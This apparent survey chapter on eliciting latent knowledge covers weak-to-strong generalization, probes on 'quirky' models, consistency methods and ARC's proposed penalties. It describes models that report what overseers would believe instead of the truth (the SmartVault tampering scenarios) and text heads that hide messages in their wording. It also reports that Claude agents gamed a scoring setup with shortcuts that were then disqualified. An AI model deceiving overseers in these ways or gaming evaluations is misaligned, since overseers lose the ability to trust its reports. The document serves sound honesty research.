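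Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. The models gave the illusory answer 71% to 89% of the time when asked which line *looks* longer, or the equivalent for other illusions, even when they had just been told the truth in the prompt. When asked which line is *actually* longer, they gave it only 0.4% to 13% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it could reason before answering.

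Both answers can be right, because the second question is about how people see the picture. A text head that can report the lengths and predict a describer's impression would give both answers.

The models' answers also depended on the details of each picture, so they weren't simply stock answers. Watanabe reversed the parts of each drawing that cause the illusion. When Sonnet could reason and named one side as longer, larger or lighter, 85% of its choices matched the illusion, even after it was told the truth. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still picture seems to turn, and the order of light and dark patches determines the direction. When the prompt gave no hints, 99% of the directions Sonnet named were the ones people would report. Nothing in the picture moves, so these answers describe a viewer's experience.

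For other figures, recognizing the figure was enough for the models to report the illusion. Both nearly always reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure where people don't see one, and motion in two patterns that Watanabe had altered to look still.

Watanabe notes that the data can't show whether the models process illusions somewhat as people do or have learned how people describe them. Researchers face similar doubts when they train language models to answer questions about another model's activations.

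### Comparing the model's errors with people's

To separate imitation from the other explanations, researchers need both pictures that people misjudge in a known way and evidence that the encoder has the correct value. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) come close in *Anchored, Not Graded*. They showed models surfaces covered in dots and asked how steeply the surfaces slanted, with changes in the dots' size and shape as the only clue.

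In earlier experiments, people's estimates of the slant of such surfaces rose with the true slant but were much too low, at about 0.56 times the correct angle for regular dots. For a surface at 50°, a text head that imitated people would output about 28°, while one that translated the encoder's information would output about 50°.

The models did neither, and mostly answered 0°, 45° or −45° whatever the surface looked like. Labeled examples in the prompt didn't help. Yet probes on the visual half of four models found numbers that closely followed the geometry. This pattern is good evidence that the models weren't imitating human observers. Their preference for a few round numbers probably comes from ordinary text, where such numbers are common, while their failure to use the slant at all suggests that they weren't trained to do so.

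Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2,000 surfaces with known slants reduced its average error from 48.3° to 4.7°. Before training, it gave three different answers to the 400 test pictures. Afterwards it gave 171, though they still clustered around certain values. It also learned to tell whether two surfaces met in a ridge or a valley with 96.8% accuracy, compared with about 86% for people. The labels came from the program that drew the surfaces, so they contained no human mistakes for the model to learn.

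## Strong models trained on the labels of weaker supervisors

Human describers make mistakes, and to test whether a model copies them, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. One way is to have a small model label a task with known answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI took this approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models about as capable as GPT-2 to label training examples for GPT-4. The small model stands in for the human describer, and GPT-4 for a model that knows more than the people who train it.

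### How the experiment works

For each task, Burns and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do the task. Its score is the ceiling.

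They then calculated how much of the gap the student had recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that copies every label, as a human simulator would, scores 60% and recovers none of it.

The researchers had some reason to expect the strong model to do better than copy its weak supervisor's labels. A large language model has already learned a lot about common tasks from ordinary text, so the labels may only need to indicate which task to do.

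### How much the students recovered

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, reward modeling (predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer), and 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
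|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | An extra loss term for confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but above 40% for some small gaps | A chain of models, each labeling for a slightly larger one |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training on the text of the conversations first, without the preferences |

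Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. But the poor result on reward modeling matters most in practice, because developers use reward models to train chatbots.

The confidence term rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they disagree with the label. Suppose the label is "yes" but the student gives "no" a probability of 0.8. Cross-entropy pushes the student towards "yes", while the extra term pushes it further towards "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding the term raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, presumably because their predictions are less reliable.

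### How often they copied mistakes

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor. With ordinary training, the two often agreed on noticeably more examples than the supervisor had right, which can only happen if the student copies mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 60% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, at least 20% of all examples are mistakes they share.

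Students tended to learn the task before they learned their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and began to fall before the first pass through the data was complete. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 on reward modeling, but identifying that moment requires correct labels. The decline is expected, because a text head with unlimited capacity and data would end up predicting its labeler exactly.

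Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence term reduced copying further, and in a few settings the student's answers were correct more often than they matched its training labels.

This result may not carry over to human labelers, though it would be very good news if it did. GPT-4 was never trained to predict a small language model's mistakes, whereas a model trained on human text has been trained extensively to predict people, so human mistakes may be much easier for it to copy. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiment and the problem they care about.

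They tried an extreme version of it, making copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to each prompt in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average share recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. So the good results seem to depend heavily on the supervisor being hard for the student to predict.

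### A bound on the student's error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result that helps explain this. It applies to tasks where the answer is a number and the loss is the squared error. Let f be the true answer, w the teacher's label and s the trained student's answer, and let E be the average over examples. Then:

E(s − f)² ≤ E(w − f)² − E(s − w)²

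The last term is the misfit, or how far the student still is from the labels after training. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. A student that can copy every error has a misfit of zero, so the theorem guarantees only that its error is at most the teacher's 0.20.

The theorem requires the student to find the best fit to the labels within a set of functions. The set must contain the true answer, and it must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Training only the last linear layer of a network satisfies the convexity condition.

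To prove the bound, split the teacher's error around the student's answer:

E(w − f)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2E[(w − s)(s − f)]

This gives the bound as long as the last term isn't negative. Now move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth. Convexity guarantees that the new function is still in the set. Its squared distance from the labels differs from the old one by:

2t E[(w − s)(s − f)] + t² E(s − f)²

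The student was already as close to the labels as the set allows, so this change can't be negative. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves 2E[(w − s)(s − f)] ≥ 0, as required.

Charikar and colleagues trained linear layers on top of a 12-layer model of molecules, using labels from two-layer models. The gain was close to the misfit, but the guarantee didn't hold exactly. For the best student on one dataset, the teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90, while the student's true error was 1.07. This can happen when the student's features can't express the true answer, and the theorem then needs extra error terms.

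Misfit isn't a good sign in itself, either. When the researchers swapped the models' roles, making the better one the teacher, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to classification with cross-entropy, the loss that text heads use. It also relaxes the convexity condition by averaging several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the original proof towards KL divergence.

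### Random and systematic mistakes

For a student that trains only a linear layer, the bound has a simple interpretation. Write the teacher's label as w = f + e, where e is its error. If the student's features can express f, the best fit is f plus whatever part of e a linear layer can reproduce. The teacher's error then splits exactly into a part that the student copies and a part that it can't:

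0.20 = 0.15 + 0.05

If the errors are random and average out to zero for every kind of input, a student with enough data can't copy any of them, so all 0.20 becomes misfit and the student's error approaches zero. The student copies all the errors if they follow a rule it can express.

Burns and colleagues had seen the same pattern in classification. They trained linear probes on a language model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the activations and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor perfectly, and it did hardly any better than the supervisor. They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student trained on these was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the supervisor's own labels, the student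 removed the flips but kept the supervisor's mistakes. Only mistakes that a text head can predict favor the human simulator, so the error rate alone is a poor measure of how much harm the errors do.

The theory also suggests limiting what a text head can express, so that it can translate the predictor's latent state but can't reproduce the describer's mistakes. This works only if the truth is easier to read from the latent state than the describer's beliefs. That is probably true for a predictor of molecules. But a predictor that has to forecast human behavior may encode both equally simply, and then a small text head could copy the describer as easily as a large one.

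### Newer models

Later work recovered nearly the whole gap on the kind of task where Burns and colleagues did worst, though only with small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used an open Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion in predicting which chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem by themselves for five days and recovered 97%.

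One of the methods that the Claude agents found recovered 78% by modeling the supervisor's mistakes. It resembles Tanno and colleagues' confusion matrices for annotators, except that the error rates differ from example to example:

1. Before any training, ask the large model for its own preference in several different wordings.
2. Estimate how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example, based on its confidence, the large model's preference, how stable that preference is, and whether the two agree.
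3. Use Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the large model's preference, which gives a corrected label.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, then use its predictions to repeat the correction.

Labels alone usually can't distinguish a describer's habits from facts about the scene. To separate them, this method also uses the large model's own predictions, so it can only work where those predictions are good. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own preference data, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

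Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap when the team applied it to math problems and 47% when they applied it to coding. The 97% may be somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The agents also found ways to score well without learning from the supervisor. On math, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. The team disqualified these entries.

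*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model without a supervisor. The method searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that obey simple rules, such as that two different answers to a math problem can't both be right. One test asked which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time. A model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, as often as one trained on correct labels and clearly more often than one trained on human labels.

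This is a real case of a model having information that its describers lacked, and training on the describers' labels hid some of it. But the method finds whichever concept is most natural to the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those containing the word "sun", the method did no better than guessing, as they had expected. This limitation could be dangerous in the vault, where labels that match what people would believe about the diamond may be as consistent, and as easy to predict from one another, as true labels.

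### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

A model may also represent the right answer internally while it outputs a mistake that it learned from its labels. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests whether probes can recover the right answer in such cases. It uses 96 models, made by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition problems, for instance, the model should accept a sum in a "Bob" prompt only when the sum's first digit is one too high.

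The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A developer would be in a similar position if people could check only easy answers and the model might be untruthful about hard ones. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is always the one the model learned to output, so a probe could fit its training data by learning to predict either the correct answer or the model's output.

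Most of the probes learned something close to the correct answer. On Bob's hard questions, the best kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, while probes trained on Bob's own wrong labels scored 0.53. Probes trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best probes recovered about 75% of the gap between those last two scores, and 89% when the questions didn't get harder. Probes trained to find consistent answers, without using labels, recovered about 54%.

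The share of the gap recovered varied widely between datasets, from 40% for science questions to 92% for whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, leaving out two datasets where there was almost no gap to recover. Probes on the network's middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of question it was trained on. A developer could apply this rule without any labels for Bob.

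Jayabahu also found that a probe trained on cases where two candidate answers agree can learn to predict either one when they differ, so the good results here depended partly on choosing a sensible layer.

These models also had an advantage over a text head trained on a describer's labels, because their training included correct answers to Alice's questions, even hard ones. That training rewarded them for continuing to work out the truth, which a model trained only on Bob's answers might have stopped doing.

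### Christiano's test of whether honesty generalizes

Christiano had proposed a more general test in 2021, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Experimenters would take a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text and train it to answer questions in English about French grammar and the meanings of French words. They would then ask it a kind of question it was not trained to answer, such as whether the author sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word, but its answers might not reflect what it learned. The experimenters can grade the answers by asking people who speak both languages.

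Christiano guessed that training on the first two kinds of question would not be enough, but he thought it much more likely to work if people also penalized implausible answers about tone. Someone who speaks no French can still see that a definition of a word doesn't answer a question about the author's feelings. Such checks would leave only models that tell the truth and models that bluff convincingly, and telling the truth might then be easier to learn than bluffing. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

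In the comments on the proposal, a skeptic put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The skeptic's main objection was that answers anywhere between complete honesty and convincing nonsense could pass plausibility checks. Christiano replied that it takes a great deal of understanding to produce answers that stay coherent however people investigate them, so few ways of answering other than honesty might pass. To succeed for Christiano's purposes, the answers would have to reflect everything the system knows, which none of the students or probes above achieved.

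Researchers have since carried out parts of this plan. Christiano suggested testing whether models generalize from simple sentences to complex ones. Mallen and colleagues ran a similar test from easy questions to hard ones, though they read the answers with probes instead of training the model to give them. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, or slightly worse.

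To test generalization between subjects, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a probe on simple comparisons of numbers and applied it to math word problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They also tested methods that use no labels. Then they added a sentence to the prompt in which a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This made the methods less accurate, because their predictions depended partly on the character's opinion instead of the math. On a set of political claims, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning even when the prompt was about whether the claims were accurate.

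Canavan and colleagues also combined labels for easy questions with a search for consistent answers to hard ones, roughly the approach Christiano had hoped would work. This helped in some cases but not reliably. Most of these tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

Christiano's biggest worry about his experiment was that people often write honest answers to questions about French, so a model could learn to give them from its pretraining text. He suggested using a subject the text doesn't cover, such as a game the model has learned by playing. Burns and colleagues' test with images comes closest to this. The student was a linear layer on top of DINO, an image model trained without labels or text, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the images, and a student trained on its labels reached 64.2%,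 out of a possible 74.9%. But AlexNet had labeled examples of every kind of object in the test, so the student never had to name a kind of object that was missing from its training labels.

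## Penalties meant to favour direct translation

When every label is correct, a human simulator and a direct translator have the same loss, so training on more labels of the same kind can't favour either one. A regularizer might, because it can depend on how a text head computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues examine five such penalties. For each, they explain why it might be lower for the direct translator, then look for a predictor that would make it lower for the human simulator.

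Their counterexamples only have to be possible, because they want a method that works however the predictor represents the world. They fear that anything weaker could stop working with little warning as AI systems improve. A penalty that fails on one of these counterexamples might still work on most real predictors. Most of the evidence is theoretical, though researchers have tested some consistency penalties on language models.

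### Complexity

A direct translator seems simpler than a human simulator, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while a simulator has to contain a model of how the describer thinks. Developers already use penalties that push networks towards simplicity, such as weight decay, which adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss.

A hypothetical example shows when this would work. Suppose a model of the describer takes 1,000,000 bits to specify and the questions involve 1,000 concepts. Each concept takes 50 bits to translate from a simple predictor and 10,000 bits from a complex one.

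| Text head | Bits with a simple predictor | Bits with a complex predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Direct translator | 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 | 1,000 × 10,000 = 10,000,000 |

The penalty favours translation by 950,000 bits in the first case and imitation by 9,000,000 bits in the second. The two text heads receive equal penalties at 1,000 bits per concept. The number of bits needed to model the describer stays the same as predictors grow, while the number needed for translation has no obvious limit.

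Developers could train a separate text head for each concept. A human simulator that answers questions only about diamonds would still need its whole model of the describer, which takes 1,000,000 bits, while direct translation would need only 10,000 bits even with the complex predictor. The penalty would therefore favour translation. But it would stop doing so if translation needed 1,000,000 bits per concept, and a strange enough predictor could require even more.

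Christiano and colleagues make the counterexample precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The describers see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or move. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The describers' rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough.

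### Computation time

A penalty on the text head's computation time might favour direct translation, because a direct translator can look up what a human simulator has to infer from the video.

But looking up an answer can also be slow. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ variables, the answer to a simple question about the diamond might depend on very many of them. The describer's net doesn't grow with the predictor, so once the predictor is large enough, simulating the describer could be quicker.

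The direct translator has one advantage that could grow with the predictor, because it reuses the predictor's conclusions while a human simulator has to draw its own. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as working out the contents of a well-encrypted message just by looking at it, but that one would probably defeat the direct translator too. The penalty needs training questions that are hard to answer from the video, easy to answer from the latent state, and still possible for describers to label correctly. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a dataset exists, so they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the one for complexity.

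### Dependence on late variables

The predictor computes the final video last. A human simulator needs that video, whereas a direct translator could use numbers the predictor computed earlier. So the third penalty adds up the computation the predictor needed to produce the numbers that the text head reads. It also counts the text head's own computation, because otherwise the head could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the work itself.

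Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that rips after the robber has gone. A direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the camera will show the rip.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a more careful robber, who tampers first and steals only if nobody will notice:

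1. The robber alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place.
2. At this point, the predictor has computed enough to determine what a describer will believe, but not whether there will be a theft.
3. The robber makes sure that nobody will find out, and takes the diamond.

Because the penalty rewards stopping early, a text head can do well by searching for any argument that settles the answer. The direct translator has to keep searching until it determines whether the diamond is there. A worse text head stops when it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that the describer will believe it is safe, so it stops after the robber's first step and answers "Yes".

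On training clips that describers label correctly, a text head that predicts the describer gives the same right answers as a direct translator. If its shortcut uses less computation on those clips, the penalty favours it over the direct translator.

### Working with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To tell whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor's net are equal. In a different predictor, those variables would mean something else, and the translator's answers would be gibberish. A human simulator reads only the predicted video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way.

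Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a text head works with. Nobody can count these directly, so the training process would search for an alternative predictor that is simpler than the real one but still gets plausible answers from the text head. The penalty would be higher when such a predictor is easier to find.

Another, more principled reason for this penalty is that a direct translator's parameters could also help specify the predictor, just as a dictionary contains information about the language it translates. If they did this efficiently enough, the predictor and direct translator together might take fewer bits to specify than the predictor and a human simulator.

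The penalty fails if a human simulator can be made artificially specific to one predictor. Such a text head memorizes what that predictor should look like and makes a random check of it before each answer. If the check succeeds, the text head predicts the describer; otherwise it outputs nonsense. It works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the lowest possible penalty, and the checks take little computation.

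Memorizing the predictor would usually take many bits, so the penalty might rule out this trick. But even an enormous predictor, such as a simulation of vast numbers of atoms that all obey the same few laws, can have a short description. A good predictor must also include information about what the world contains to begin with, including people and their psychology, and this information can't be short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

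### Letting translation pay for itself

Christiano had tried to use a similar saving earlier in 2021. He proposed learning a head that translates (10,000 bits in his invented example) and a head that predicts people's answers (1,000 bits) together with their shared world model (N bits), in two stages:

1. Specify both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
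2. Fill in the rest at random, again and again, until the two heads agree on the training questions.

Most random versions of the second half contain people who use words wrongly, so their answers don't match the translations. If only one version in 2^10,000 produces agreement, the requirement to agree does the work of 10,000 bits. The second stage then takes only N/2 − 10,000 bits, and the total is:

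(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This is what the head that predicts people would have cost without the other one, so the translation has paid for itself.

To break the resulting tie, Christiano suggested adding questions that ordinary labelers get wrong but a more careful process, with help from AI systems, gets right. A head that predicts the ordinary labelers would no longer fit the data. A head that predicts the careful process would fit, but he hoped it would take more bits to specify and that requiring it to agree with the ordinary labelers would save few of those bits. He called the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic".

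The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger looked for flaws in the first part of the proposal in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The most damaging flaw is that a model could impose many conditions on the second stage other than agreement between the heads. It could instead require the world model to predict the second half of every training input from the first half. This condition takes few bits to state and would determine most of the world model, probably including how people use language. A model with a direct translator could impose it too, but requiring the heads to agree would then save few additional bits, not enough to offset the bits needed to specify the translation.

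Hubinger's repair requires agreement on all possible inputs, so that the condition contains no information about the training data. But people can't understand every possible input, so the check has to skip questions that the people in the world model wouldn't understand. A world model whose people understand nothing then passes automatically. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the repaired version, unless someone can define a set of basic questions without referring to a model of people. Hubinger thinks that might not be very difficult.

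A subtler problem is that the training process could save bits by changing what people in the world model do. Someone who lived for a million years would be complicated to model, so a world model in which people never choose to live that long takes fewer bits. Hubinger suggests a partial fix, but doesn't know whether it would work in a neural network.

### Inconsistency across inputs

A human simulator processes each video separately, so its answers may be inconsistent across videos. For instance, a person comparing the robber's ninth and tenth attempts to raise the screen would see nearly identical actions and might wonder why the text head reports a theft in only one.

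Christiano and colleagues also give a statistical example. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault intervenes. Normally the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond merely looks safe. Sometimes the vault's plan repeatedly accesses the same memory location, which can corrupt the camera's data. This raises the chance of tampering to 49%, which the predictor takes into account. The describer can see the repeated access but doesn't know that it matters.

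In plans with repeated access, the diamond looks safe about half the time. Each time, the human simulator reasons as the describer would, that either the vault stopped the robber or there was tampering, and that both are equally likely. Over many such plans, the text heads report the following:

| | Tampering | Robber stopped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1%, though independent events would give about 6% |
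| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5%, as expected for independent events |

The human simulator makes tampering and successful defense look like alternatives that rarely occur together, but they are unrelated in the predictor's model. A penalty on such unexplained correlations would therefore favor the direct translator.

A text head could avoid this penalty by starting with the describer's probable answers, looking for suspicious correlations and adjusting the answers to remove them. To do this, it needs information about where the describer's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor many times could provide that information, but it would be slow, and a penalty on computation might then favour direct translation. Christiano and colleagues respond that a model only twice as large as the describer's might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times as large as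 the describer's model, even repeated use of that intermediate model takes little computation by comparison. They say their general case against consistency checks is far from conclusive, and that some check might still give direct translation a large advantage.

### Consistency probes for language models

The simplest consistency check compares a statement with its negation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) uses this to train a probe without labels, a method called contrast-consistent search. Researchers write each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the language model's activations for both. They subtract the average activation for each ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training minimizes:

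[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The hope was that few features of a language model other than truth would have this structure.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for every yes-or-no feature of the questions, there is a probe with zero loss under contrast-consistent search. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output p(yes) = h(q) and p(no) = 1 − h(q). The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The feature could be "the correct answer is yes" or "a describer would say yes". The proof doesn't show that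 training will find such a probe, or that a simple probe can express it. As with the human simulator and the direct translator, the two probes have equal loss, so something other than the loss determines which one training finds.

In practice, the probes tended to find whatever was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues took movie reviews and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. They trained probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of them detected the added word perfectly.

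The next experiment is closer to the describer problem. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews with whom everyone agrees, and stated her opinion of a review. The researchers had chosen this opinion at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. For a version of the T5 language model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general views without stating her opinion of each example. Almost half the probes still learned her opinion on the relevant examples, and these probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

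The consistency loss may contribute little to the probes' performance. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most, is about 97% to 98% as effective when applied to the differences between the two versions' activations. This fits the idea that the probes find prominent features, and that truth is sometimes the most prominent one. Still, in the tests with models that answered wrongly for Bob, probes trained for consistency recovered about half of the gap.

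*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately before probing, to stop a distracting feature such as Alice's opinion from dominating the data. On Mistral-7B, most ordinary probes did no better than chance when the prompt included Alice's opinion, and this change raised their average accuracy. But it can only help if the distracting feature separates the activations into groups. A describer's beliefs would agree with the truth on most inputs, so they might not separate the activations this way.

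Thefts would also be rare in a real vault, but some consistency methods assume that about half the statements are true. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of such imbalances by training probes on sequences of computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, and on math solutions with varying proportions of correct ones. They also mixed math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on these tests.

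*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects consistency to complexity. It calls a set of answers coherent if a pretrained language model gives them a high joint probability. Such a set has a short description under that model, so searching for coherent answers amounts to penalizing complexity as measured by the model. The paper proves that this improves a model's answers when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. For a text head, the risk is again that people's mistaken beliefs are as easy to predict as the truth.

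### Proposals from the prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited others to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in prizes. The main prizes went to proposals that overcame every counterexample its researchers had listed. The researchers then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

One group of proposals rewards a text head for varied answers. A human simulator gives the same answer for any two scenes that look the same on camera, so training could reward answers that are hard to predict or that change with the latent state.

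A human simulator can earn this reward by using the latent state as a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of a random choice. If a describer would think that 5% of quiet videos hide a theft, the text head could answer "No" for a random 5% of them, regardless of where the diamond is. Its answers vary with the latent state and match the describer's beliefs on average, but they contain no information about actual thefts. Some entrants required the answers to be useful to a second model, which makes this trick harder but lets the text head hide messages in its wording.

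Other entrants wanted to keep the text head from learning human psychology. A human simulator must contain something like a model of a person, so another network could try to predict human behavior from the text head's activations, and the text head would get a penalty whenever this worked. A direct translator's activations should be less useful for predicting human behavior.

The counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. Cryptographers think it may be possible to rewrite a program so that it still works but nobody can learn anything useful from its code, and much weaker scrambling would be enough here. If simulating a person is far simpler and faster than translating, a scrambled simulator could be too, in which case penalties on complexity and time would still favour it over direct translation. Scrambling also defeats a revised version of the many-predictors penalty, which adds a penalty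 for text heads that would be easy to adapt to other predictors.

Several other ideas try to use differences between the text heads' inputs or histories:

- **Continuity.** A text head gets a penalty if its answers change a lot when the latent state changes a little, as a human simulator's do between the robber's ninth and tenth attempts. But a predictor might store facts as something like sentences. Adding "not" is a small change to a sentence that reverses its meaning, so a direct translator would have to change its answer abruptly.
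- **Compression.** Another network shrinks the latent state until it can still answer many questions but no longer reveals what the camera shows. The best way to shrink it might be to simulate the describer and store only the resulting beliefs. The center's researchers weren't sure that any network could do this efficiently, and thought that the proposal really does make a human simulator's task harder.
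- **Gradual training.** Developers train a series of increasingly capable predictors and adapt the text head to each in turn. If it starts as a direct translator, small updates might keep it one. However, a predictor may develop a completely new way of representing the world alongside its old one. The text head would then need a whole new translation at once, and it could be simpler to add a human simulator for that part.

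The idea behind gradual training is close to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest because this takes only small changes. The approach can fail even if the predictor changes gradually, because a new way of representing the world can barely affect its predictions at first and still need a complete translation.

### Which penalties looked promising

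Christiano and colleagues thought that penalties on computation, including the one on late variables, gave direct translation a meaningful advantage. Even the text head that the careful robber defeats has to translate whenever it has no shortcut. Developers might be able to learn the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces and then use only the translation. The researchers put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this to work below 50%.

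They also saw significant promise in penalizing text heads that work with many predictors when the text head is much simpler than the predictor, which they considered typical. For simpler predictors, they suggested using consistency to shorten the text head as well. The text head might specify only that a diamond is rare, hard and sparkly, and the training process would then search for the arrangement of the predictor's variables that fits. It is difficult to describe this search so that it doesn't find a human simulator instead.

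The researchers were probably most excited about penalising a text head based on why its answers are consistent. People expect a diamond in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. If the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them, that connection explains why a direct translator's answers agree. A human simulator's answers agree because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. A penalty could favour explanations that are simple or that depend on the predictor's structure. The researchers said they couldn't yet define exactly what counts as an explanation.

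When the center published these ideas in December 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for every possible predictor at about 50%. After the contest, one of the center's researchers put the chance of a worst-case solution at about one in three. Nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but the team hadn't found a fundamental reason for the problem to be impossible.

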